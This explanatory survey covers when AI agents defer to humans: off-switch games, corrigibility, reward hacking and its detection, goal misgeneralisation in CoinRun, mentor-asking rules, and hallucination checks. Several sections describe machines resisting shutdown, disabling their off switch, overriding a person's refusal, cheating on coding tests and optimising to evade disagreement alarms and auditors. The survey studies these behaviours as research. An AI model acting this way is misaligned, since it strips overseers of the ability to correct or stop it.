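Deferral costs less when the first model is better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tests fast decision models that send their uncertain cases to Claude Opus. On one test set, the weakest model had to send 80 per cent of cases to come within one percentage point of Opus's accuracy. A stronger one, Jev 1.14, sent 10 per cent and scored 90.7 per cent, compared with 91.7 per cent for Opus alone. This cost 15 per cent as much as using Opus alone.

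### Optimising against the alarm

When developers subtract a penalty for disagreement from the reward, the language model learns to avoid disagreement between the reward models as well as to earn high scores. Suppose 1,000 high-scoring answers include 80 that only some reward models overrate and 20 that all of them overrate. A perfect disagreement test removes the 80, leaving 20 overrated answers among 920, or about 2 per cent. If further training increases those 20 to 200 while the other 900 answers stay the same, about 18 per cent of the answers are overrated, and the test detects none of them.

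Developers can search for errors in advance, as researchers did with KataGo. Bukharin and colleagues used an adversary to look for answers that one reward model scored high and another scored low. Human judges confirmed that 79 per cent of its attacks succeeded against Nemotron-4 340B, one of the largest open reward models. That model sometimes gave high scores to text without punctuation, and another reward model favoured answers that repeated the prompt.

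Adding about 1,000 of these answers as examples to reject in the training data let reinforcement learning run about three times as long before reward hacking appeared. After two rounds of this training, the attack stopped working. But the attack could find only errors on which the two reward models disagreed.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a detector against a language model that tried to evade it. The detector, called the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuinely good. The other model, the Hacker, earns

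reward score + λ log A − KL penalty

It therefore does best with answers that score highly and that the Auditor rates as genuine. As the Hacker finds new exploits, the Auditor trains on them and on stored older exploits that it had missed.

The reward scores barely distinguished these exploits from genuine answers. In a test of 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all high-scoring, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor's average estimate was 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits. The reward model's activations contained a signal that its score did not reflect, as KataGo's did for rings. The Hacker supplied the examples the Auditor needed to learn that signal.

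Beigi and colleagues then stopped training the Auditor and used it in ordinary reinforcement learning, multiplying each reward by A² or A³. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training method | Gives in to a user's wrong objection | Cheats on coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Single reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Mean of several reward models | 49.8% | 40.6% |
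| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The Auditor did best on both tasks, but the model still cheated on coding tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning. The Auditor also stayed fixed while the language model optimised against it. Beigi and colleagues argue that ordinary training puts less pressure on the Auditor than the Hacker did. Their main experiments do not include a new Hacker trained against the finished Auditor, the kind of test that broke KataGo's defences.

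The Auditor also had trouble with kinds of exploit it hadn't been trained on. When trained on answers that give in to the user, it ranked genuine answers above needlessly long ones about three quarters of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When trained on either of these exploits and tested on cheating in coding tests, or the reverse, it ranked the genuine answer higher only 55 to 62 per cent of the time.

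## The off-switch game: when an agent has a reason to defer

A warning that an estimate is unreliable helps only if the agent acts on it. In the reward-model experiments, a separate program sent the uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge. An agent that chooses its own actions might ignore the warning if it estimates that asking for help would be worse. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when such an agent prefers to ask, using a simple game between a machine and a person who can switch it off.

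### The value of letting a person decide

The machine is considering an action that is worth U to the person. It wants to do what is best for the person but is unsure what U is. It has three options:

1. Act at once, which gives U.
2. Shut itself down, which gives 0.
3. Propose the action and wait. The person either approves it, which gives U, or switches the machine off, which gives 0.

A perfectly rational person who knows U approves the action if U is positive and switches the machine off if U is negative. The third option therefore gives max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Without the person, the machine can only compare the average value of acting with 0. The gain from deferring is

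gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the machine's beliefs about U. The gain is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. The formula can also be written as

gain = the smaller of E[max(U, 0)] and E[max(−U, 0)]

The first of these averages measures the action's possible benefit and the second measures its possible harm. If the machine is sure that U is positive, the second is zero, and if it is sure that U is negative, the first is zero. The machine gains nothing by deferring in either case.

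Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting averages 6 − 8 = −2, shutting down gives 0, and deferring averages 0.6 × 10 = 6. Deferring therefore gains the machine 6 points over shutting down, its next best option.

The gain comes from what the person knows and the machine doesn't, so there is none if U depends only on chance.

### A confident error removes the reason to ask

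Now suppose the machine wrongly assigns a probability of 0.99 to +10. By its own calculation, acting is worth 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9, a gain of 0.2. If deferring also carries a penalty of 0.5, perhaps because it takes up the person's time, the machine acts without deferring. Acting actually yields −2 on average, whereas deferring would have yielded 6 − 0.5 = 5.5.

With these payoffs, the machine asks only if it puts the probability of +10 between 0.05 and 0.975. A mistaken estimate of 0.99 can be stable, as KataGo's was while its opponent prepared the ring. A volatility alarm would then stay silent, and the machine would not ask, because the expected benefit calculated from that estimate would be too small.

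Designers could try to avoid this by making the machine doubt everything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to ask but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### When the person makes mistakes

An agent has less reason to defer if the person might give the wrong answer. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

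In the worked example, suppose asking has no penalty but the person gives the wrong answer with probability e. Deferring then has an average payoff of 6 − 14e, so a machine with correct beliefs should defer unless the person is wrong more than 43 per cent of the time. The machine whose belief is 0.99 values deferring at 9.9 − 10.1e, so it stops deferring if it expects the person to be wrong more than about 2 per cent of the time.

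Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, makes a similar point with a machine deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The machine believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer misrepresents her wishes more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, the machine does better by booking without asking.

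At an error rate of 2 per cent, the machine would prefer to book the hotel even after Alice refused. Her refusal makes it about 84 per cent likely that she dislikes the hotel, but she would lose only 5 points on average if she dislikes it and gain 45 if she likes it. Neth concludes that a machine can prefer to hear a person's answer without being willing to follow it.

People may be less likely to make mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by assuming that the person approves an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. For a machine whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that it defers exactly when

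|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

With μ = 2 and β = 1, a machine with a standard deviation of 3 defers, because μ is below the limit of 4.5. If the standard deviation is 1, the limit drops to 0.5, which is below μ, so the machine acts. Agrawal and colleagues also show that machines that would each defer alone may not defer when they act together. The exception is when the value of their joint action is the sum of the separate values.

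Neth accepts that a machine can reasonably overrule people who are likely to be wrong if its prior, the beliefs it starts with, is reasonable. But the game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior may be just as hard.

### When each side knows something different

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a machine has code for deleting some files. It knows whether the code is legacy or modern, and only the person knows which operating system the computer has. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

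| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person does best by approving only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75 if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then avoid the crash worth −5 without blocking the legacy code.

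Giving the person more information can also lead to less deferral. In a variant with three operating systems, the machine does best by always asking when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the full number, the best average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the machine runs one type of code without asking.

Garber and colleagues assume that the machine's beliefs are correct, so it decides without asking the person only when that helps them on average. In the cyclic attack, KataGo's estimates were wrong and gave it no reason to defer to an amateur.

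### A wrong model of what people want

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the machine's model of human preferences contains a programming error. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's goals by interacting with them. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

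In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of cases, a sign error makes the machine calculate 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at either 2 or 54 and takes it even if the person tells it to shut down. The person therefore loses 50 points in 5 per cent of cases, an average loss of 2.5 over all cases. The person can never gain more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value.

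The faulty machine is still uncertain about θ, but this gives it no reason to defer because it rates the action as good for both values. An ensemble whose members share an error has the same problem.

A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an analysis of the game's assumptions, replies that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly. Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant for those cases, so it should depend on as few other parts of the system as possible.

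### When the machine expects to learn nothing more

Even without a programming error, the machine gains less from deferring as it learns what people want. This is harmless if it learns correctly, but if it ends up with the wrong goal, it has no reason to accept correction. This objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference.

The machine may also foresee this and resist being switched off while it is still learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that if the machine can get the same information elsewhere, it may disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

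Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem using a machine that assigns equal probability to people wanting red paperclips and people wanting yellow staples. If it guesses, it expects to achieve half of the maximum value. It would prefer being switched off to guessing if it expected people to achieve more than half by themselves. But it expects to do better still by resisting, finding out whether people want paperclips or staples, and making those. If people want neither, the machine cannot learn this, because its prior gives that possibility zero probability.

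*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives a milder example with 100 rounds and two actions, worth −1 and +1. The machine proposes the first action and the person tells it to shut down. The machine does better if it stays on and proposes the second action in the next round. Letting the person answer "wait" solves this problem, because they can then reject an action without ending the game.

Astral Codex Ten also reports an exchange between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the original game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defends the objection. Russell replies that the paperclip example depends on a prior that gives zero probability to what people really want, and that a machine with a better prior would stay cautious and keep asking. He adds that a machine whose final goal was wrong by only 0.1 per cent would probably still serve people better than their own efforts.

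Yudkowsky answers that the machine stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen before it is certain. He also thinks any learning rule people can currently write down would end up far from human values. The main disagreement is whether the machine could learn a wrong model that no evidence would correct.

KataGo gives some support to Yudkowsky's side, since it became superhuman through self-play without learning to judge rings of stones. But KataGo learned from a narrow set of games and had no explicit uncertainty about its goal. Its failure shows that extensive learning can leave a serious error in place, but it doesn't show that a machine designed to keep asking people would make the same kind of error about their values.

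### Forcing the machine to ask

Designers can instead require the machine to ask a person whenever some measurement passes a threshold, regardless of how useful it expects the answer to be. This requirement holds even if the machine rates the person as unreliable or expects to learn the answer elsewhere.

A rule that forces the machine to ask still misses stable errors if it relies on a measurement computed from the beliefs that contain those errors. In the worked example, the standard deviation of the payoff is 14.7 under the correct probabilities and 3.0 under the wrong ones. With a threshold of 5, the rule would make the machine ask in the first case but not in the second, where asking matters because the machine would otherwise act.

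The rule could instead depend on the type of action, such as deleting files or spending money. This would catch some confident errors but lead to more unnecessary questions. Suppose the machine estimates a 0.99 probability of success for many actions and is usually right, but for some of them the true probability is 0.6. With a penalty of 0.5 points for asking, the net effect of asking is a loss of 0.3 points when the estimate is right and a gain of 7.5 when it is wrong. Always asking is therefore worthwhile if the estimate is wrong for more than about 4 per cent of these actions. An adversary that can find such errors could push the share much higher.

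A machine that constantly asks questions is useless where errors are rare or do little harm. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a hypothetical household robot that asks permission before picking up a mug or touching a cushion. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) points out that if the machine asks every time, the person also can't infer anything from being asked.

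In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes giving the machine a separate reward for deferring, weighted so heavily that the task reward can never outweigh it. Waiting for the person earns +1, while acting without approval or shutting itself down earns −1. If the machine had only this reward and the task reward, and task payoffs stayed between −20 and +20, a weight above 20 would be enough. The machine would then wait even if it were 99 per cent sure that the action was good.

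Nayebi's full design has five rewards and makes the machine defer in a one-step game even when the person is imperfect. The outcome can still be bad, because the person may approve a harmful action. The proof that people benefit on average assumes that they switch the machine off whenever they should expect the action to do harm. When the machine learns the rewards from data, errors in the learned rewards can also make it unsafe.

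A machine may also avoid situations in which the rule applies. In Carey's example, hard-coding the machine to obey a shutdown command raises the expected value to 0.9, but the value becomes negative again if the faulty machine can take a route where the person cannot give the command. Rewarding the machine for shutting down makes it do so even when it is working properly. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify, in a machine that has no incentive to avoid or remove it. A volatility threshold has a similar weakness if training rewards the agent for keeping measured volatility low.

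Another approach is to let the machine learn when to ask. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the machine chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while the person chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The person can change the action only if the machine asks. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions on the rewards and the penalty for asking, if the machine benefits from acting more independently, the person is not harmed.

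One test of the game used a grid where the machine's original route crossed lava added after training. The simulated person did not know the goal and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. The machine learned to ask near the lava and act alone elsewhere, and it reached the goal without entering the lava. The person therefore needed to judge better than the machine only near the lava, but the machine had to use penalties to learn where that was.

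## Game-playing agents that can ask a mentor

Overman and Bayati's agent learned to ask for help near the lava because it had trained in the same grid. An agent facing a change it never trained on needs another way to tell when to ask. Researchers have tested several methods in video games, where an agent can hand control to a mentor that already plays well.

### A capable agent with the wrong goal

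CoinRun is a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to jump over gaps and avoid monsters to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

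Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. Outside its training conditions, the agent keeps its abilities but pursues a different goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a case that nobody had set up on purpose. An agent rewarded for visiting places in the right order learned to follow a partner that knew the order. This strategy fails if the partner visits them in the worst order.

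In the original CoinRun levels, getting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training that fits two goals equally well may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new situations. Extending the computation cannot fix this, because nothing in the agent's experience favours getting the coin over running to the right.

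When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agents missed it much less often. But developers can vary training in this way only if they know in advance which feature will change. Asking a mentor might work without that knowledge, if the agent asks at the right time.

### Rules for deciding when to ask

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level and a second agent, the mentor, with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with random coins. At every step, a rule decided whether the agent chose its own action or took the mentor's. They compared these rules:

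| Rule | When the agent asks |
|---|---|
| Highest probability | Its most likely action has a low probability |
| Highest logit | The largest raw score behind the probabilities is low |
| Sampled probability | The action it has picked has a low probability |
| Sampled logit | The action it has picked has a low raw score |
| Entropy | The probabilities are spread over many actions |
| Image anomaly | The screen looks unlike those in training |
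| Feature anomaly | The agent's internal features look unlike those in training |
| Random | With a fixed chance at every step |

Suppose the agent gives three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the threshold is 0.6. The agent never asks the mentor in this state under the highest-probability rule, but under the sampled-probability rule it asks whenever it samples one of the two unlikely actions, which happens 10 per cent of the time.

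The anomaly rules use Deep SVDD, a method that trains a network to map familiar inputs into as small a sphere as possible. An input that lands far from the centre counts as unfamiliar. Unlike model-value inconsistency, none of the rules uses the agent's value estimate.

Trinh and colleagues varied each rule's threshold and recorded how often the agent reached the coin at each rate of asking. They did not penalize the agent for asking or set a fixed limit on requests. One rule is better than another if the agent reaches the coin more often while asking on the same share of steps.

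The thresholds came from training runs. At the 20th percentile, for instance, the agent asks when its highest probability is lower than in 80 per cent of training steps. In the new levels, this threshold made it ask on almost 20 per cent of steps, and the other percentiles matched just as closely. Over a whole run, the agent's probabilities were therefore about as uncertain as in training, even though it was pursuing the wrong goal.

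### Asking at the wall

With each of the five rules based on action probabilities and logits, the agent collected more coins than it did alone, even when it asked very rarely. None of the five was significantly better than the others. But when Trinh and colleagues examined the runs, they found that the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely asked when it reached the coin.

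The random rule significantly outperformed all five. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests come earlier. Suppose the agent takes 100 steps to cross a level, then spends 100 steps at the wall, and asks for help on 10 per cent of all steps, which makes 20 requests. If it asks only at the wall, all 20 come too late, but if it asks at random, about 10 come while it is still crossing.

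The feature-anomaly rule did about as well as the random one. It also spread its requests over the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no link between these requests and the coin. The image-anomaly rule barely improved on the probability rules, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels.

These results show that the mentor is useful, but not that any of the signals is. Testing a signal requires comparing it with making the same number of requests at random. Xu and colleagues' uncertainty measure for reward models generally did better than random requests, but none of the rules in CoinRun clearly did.

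### Did the agent represent the coin?

Trinh and colleagues trained two more asking rules on the levels with random coins to find out how much better such a rule could be. Each was a network that used reinforcement learning to learn when to ask the mentor. One took the screen as input, and the other took only the first agent's internal features from the layer just before its output. Both did far better than all the earlier rules, and better than the mentor playing alone. Neither is practical, because both had to train on the levels that were supposed to be new.

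The network given the screen asked the mentor on 11.4 per cent of steps with the coin in view and never without it. The network given the features asked on 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin in view and 13.4 per cent without it. It asked mainly near ledges, where many of the coins were, and let the mentor decide how to jump.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. Running to the right was enough to succeed in training, so the agent did not need to learn to detect the coin. If that conclusion is correct, no rule that uses only those features can detect that the coin has moved.

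The evidence is strong but indirect. The second network earned rewards for collecting coins, so it would have benefited from any usable information about where they were. But an earlier layer might represent the coin even if the last one does not. Training a small classifier on each layer to predict whether the coin is in view would be a more direct test, but Trinh and colleagues do not report one. In KataGo, by contrast, some channels responded to rings of stones.

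The agents' behaviour also gives little sign that they track the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected it in 59.1 per cent of test levels, and a baseline agent in 55.5 per cent. According to the paper, the difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

### Letting the mentor finish the level

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a 2026 version of the experiment by Czempin and colleagues, in which the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent asks. The random baseline now decides whether to ask only once, at the start of each level. Neither Deep SVDD nor an ensemble beat this baseline. The two best rules were the highest-probability rule and asking with a small fixed probability at every step.

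With a fixed chance of asking at each step, an agent is more likely to ask at least once in a longer level. If the chance is 1 per cent, it does so in about 40 per cent of levels that last 50 steps and 99 per cent of those that last 500. An agent that happens to run into the coin often finishes before asking, while one that is stuck at the wall almost always asks eventually. The rule therefore responds to a lack of progress, much like Guid and Bratko's test for fortresses.

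Plaut points out that this works only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. He suggests a version in which the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal. A rule that waits for signs of failure would then be useless, because the first sign would be the agent's death.

### No single signal wins

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods of deciding when to ask a mentor across 19 environments. Three are grid mazes, 11 are video games from the Procgen collection, and five are tasks for a robot arm that follows written instructions. The agent masters one set of tasks and then faces different ones, such as larger mazes or blocks of new colours. The mentor is a policy trained on the new tasks or, for the robot arm, a program written to do them.

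These changes mostly test whether the agent asks when a task is too hard or looks unfamiliar, not whether it has learned the wrong goal.

Each step under the mentor's control incurs a penalty equal to a fraction α of the mentor's average reward per step. Suppose the mentor earns 10 points in 100 steps, or 0.1 per step. With α = 0.5, the agent loses 0.05 points for each step the mentor controls, or 2 points for 40 steps. With α = 1, leaving everything to the mentor earns about zero. Danesh and colleagues scored each method over a range of penalties.

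The agent never works with the mentor before the test, so it cannot choose a threshold by trial and error. Danesh and colleagues instead simulated the arrangement on the training tasks. They trained a deliberately weak copy of the agent, had the original agent act as its mentor, and chose the threshold that worked best for this pair.

Methods that used the rehearsal came first in 14 of the 19 environments. However, Danesh and colleagues excluded environments where they could not make a suitable weak copy, and the rehearsal had worked poorly in many of those.

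No signal was reliably the best, and the most successful methods each came first in only three of the 19 environments. Asking the mentor at random, at a rate chosen in rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Simple measures of confidence based on the agent's action scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19.

Danesh and colleagues estimated what an ideal asker could achieve by using reinforcement learning to train a network on the test tasks with the real mentor. The practical methods often scored far below this estimate, especially in the video games and robot tasks. To find out why, they replaced one part of the process at a time. Choosing thresholds with full knowledge of the test tasks made little difference, except in CoinRun and one other game. Replacing the threshold rules with the trained networks improved results substantially in 10 environments.

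This suggests that the main weakness is the kind of rule, which compares one number with the same threshold in every situation. The trained networks also did better in 15 of the 19 environments when their inputs included the raw observations, rather than only the agent's internal features and action probabilities. That fits the CoinRun result, since an agent trained only to act alone may not keep the information needed for a good asking rule.

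### A guarantee for agents that ask

Under stronger assumptions, an agent can provably learn when to ask. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent that sees a new state at each step and either acts or asks what the mentor would do. A catastrophe is any irreparable mistake. The agent never sees how risky its actions were and learns only from the mentor's answers.

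Small risks add up over many steps. An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe on each of 1,000 steps has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding it on all of them. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The mentor can be imperfect, so low regret means only that the agent is nearly as safe as the mentor.

The main assumption, which they call local generalisation, is that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. For any two states x and x′,

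|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where L is a constant. If L is 1 and the states are 0.005 apart, using the mentor's action from one state in the other adds at most half a percentage point of risk.

This assumption is not enough by itself, because Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. In their proof, the states fall into many small sections, and the right action in one section gives no information about the others. They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn from examples if mistakes were harmless.

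Their algorithm has two parts:

1. The agent asks at random steps and gives less weight to candidate policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It chooses its own actions using these weights.
2. Before acting, it looks for the most similar past state in which the mentor's answer was the action it is about to take. If even that state is too far away, it asks.

The proof multiplies two limits. The random requests limit how many times the agent's action differs from the mentor's, and the similarity check limits how much risk each difference can add. Over a million steps, with states described by a single number and L = 1, the agent's action differs from the mentor's about 100 times, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Each difference adds at most 1/10,000 to the risk, so the total added risk is at most about 1 per cent.

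In this example the agent asks the mentor on about 10 per cent of steps. Roughly 100,000 requests are random, and about 10,000 come from the similarity check. Random asking has a different purpose here than in CoinRun, where Trinh and colleagues' agent did not learn from the mentor's actions.

Both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero as the number of steps T grows. If n numbers describe each state, the regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the rate of asking as T^(−1/(4n+2)). The rate of asking falls very slowly when n is large. With n = 10, the same calculation shows that the agent would ask on about 72 per cent of a million steps.

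### When the measure of similarity leaves out the coin

The guarantee depends on a measure of distance that reflects what matters for the decision. In a version of CoinRun where running past the coin is fatal, an agent might use a measure of distance that ignores the coin. State x has a coin on a ledge above the agent, and state x′ is the same scene without the coin. The mentor jumps in x and runs right in x′.

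The measured distance between the two states is 0, so local generalisation requires running right in x to be as safe as jumping. Running right is fatal there and jumping is safe, so the assumption fails for every value of L. The agent also finds a past state at distance 0 where the mentor ran right, so the similarity check does not make it ask the mentor.

The random requests could still teach the agent to jump, if its candidate policies can take the coin into account. But it might make about 100 mistakes first, as in the earlier example, and nothing would now limit the risk of each one.

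If the agent compares raw images, the two states differ by a few pixels and the assumption can hold. Suppose the measured distance is 0.01. L must then be at least 100, because the two actions' probabilities of avoiding catastrophe differ by 1. The limit on regret grows in proportion to L, so the added risk of 1 per cent in the example becomes 100 per cent, and the guarantee no longer limits the risk.

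*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) discusses a similar case with X-rays. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a distance measure based on size alone would wrongly treat them as alike. The paper argues that a suitable measure would treat the two spots as different, and that the agent only needs to compute distances under such a measure, not to know how it describes each state.

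That requirement is still demanding. Plaut's research agenda lists as an open question whether existing anomaly detectors compute the right kind of distance. Trinh and colleagues' results suggest that Deep SVDD does not do so for the coin.

### Irreversible actions

The 2024 guarantee compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of states, so it can miss a mistake that leads to a bad state. Suppose one action leads to a state where the agent gets 1 point per step forever, and another leads to a state where it gets nothing. After choosing the second, the agent does as well as anyone could from there, so the comparison doesn't count the points it lost.

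In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues instead compare separate runs from the same start, so an agent that makes the wrong choice loses a point on every later step. They divide the agent's loss into two parts, one from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached and one from choosing worse actions in those states. They prove that the total loss is at most T + 1 times the regret for avoiding catastrophe, measured as a sum over the steps. Since that regret approaches zero, so does the average loss per step.

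When each state is described by one number and the agent runs for a million steps, the average loss and the rate of asking are both about 3 per cent, again ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs perfect distances and a lot of computation.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor. The agent can either follow a policy it has already learned or abstain, which always earns 0. Following the policy can earn at most 1 point but can lose any amount. The agent learns nothing about the policy when it abstains.

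One approach is to measure how unfamiliar a state is by its distance from a central state where the policy works well, and to assume that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the policy earns 0.8 at the centre and L is 0.5, the worst possible reward is −0.2 at a distance of 2 and −49.2 at a distance of 100. Trying the policy at a distance of 2 therefore risks little, while trying it at 100 could be disastrous.

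Their algorithm divides the states into small regions and abstains in every region beyond a certain distance. This distance grows with the number of steps available to the agent. In closer regions, the algorithm follows the policy until it has enough evidence that the region is harmful. If the states are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average loss per step compared with the best possible choices approaches zero.

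Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution is necessary, because an agent that always follows its policy on the first step can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar states are common enough. But if every state is very unfamiliar, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that the average loss approaches zero, because the agent has no safe place to experiment. Their agent relies on its measure of distance. If that measure ignored the coin, the agent would treat the altered CoinRun levels as familiar and follow its old policy past the coin.

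## Language-model agents: stopping, abstaining and asking

The agents in CoinRun could only hand control to a mentor, but a language model that is unsure can decline to answer, ask a question or report that it cannot do the task. If its answer or plan is unreliable and it does none of these, it may have failed to notice the problem, or it may have noticed and carried on anyway. A volatility test can help only in the first case.

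### Asking the same question several times

A language model generates its words partly at random, so one can measure volatility by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. Made-up answers tend to differ.

Differences in wording don't matter, though, since "Lyon" and "She was born in Lyon" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, therefore grouped answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. In the simplest version, the semantic entropy is

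H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Ten answers that all mean Lyon have an entropy of 0. If five mean Lyon, three mean Paris and two mean Nice, the entropy is 1.03. Ten different cities give 2.30.

Answers to a request to name any French city would also have high entropy, although every answer might be right. The opposite error is more serious. If the model answers Lyon all ten times and the person was born in Paris, the entropy is 0 and the test does not flag the answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues said that their method does not cover such errors, which can arise when a misconception is common in the training data.

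In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently current models answer questions that people find easy. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

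The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variations in a question family. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 per cent. Weaker models were much less consistent, and one scored only 18.6 per cent although it got at least one answer right in nearly every family.

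A drop like this is partly arithmetic, because four independent tries that each have a 97 per cent chance of success will all succeed only 89 per cent of the time. The questions were also unusually likely to cause errors, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

None of the top five models got every answer in a family wrong, which is encouraging for a volatility test. But comparing answers within a family is hard, because a variation that changes the number of mugs also changes the correct answer, and a program would have to account for that change. Repeating the identical question avoids this problem, but the model may misread the picture the same way every time.

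Resampling can also correct some errors if the program takes the most common answer. If each answer has a 97 per cent chance of being right and errors are independent, the majority of three is right 99.7 per cent of the time. Longer reasoning, another form of extension, helped far less with visual perception than with text, and visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. A model that has miscounted the mugs probably reasons from the wrong count.

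### A robot that asks when several actions remain

The 2023 paper *Robots That Ask For Help* describes KnowNo, an early system for deciding when a robot that follows spoken or written instructions should ask a person for help. KnowNo uses a language model to generate possible next actions and give each one a probability. The robot keeps the actions whose probability reaches a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks for help.

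The reward model that sent uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge also used a threshold. KnowNo chooses its threshold with a statistical method called conformal prediction. Developers collect calibration cases, example situations with a known correct action, and record the probability the model gives that action in each. They then set the threshold so that it would have kept the correct action in the share of cases they want.

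Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and the robot should keep the correct action 90 per cent of the time. The threshold is the tenth-lowest of the probabilities assigned to the 99 correct actions. If a new case is of the same kind, the probability of its correct action is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to those 99. The robot drops the correct action only if that probability is among the lowest ten, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening.

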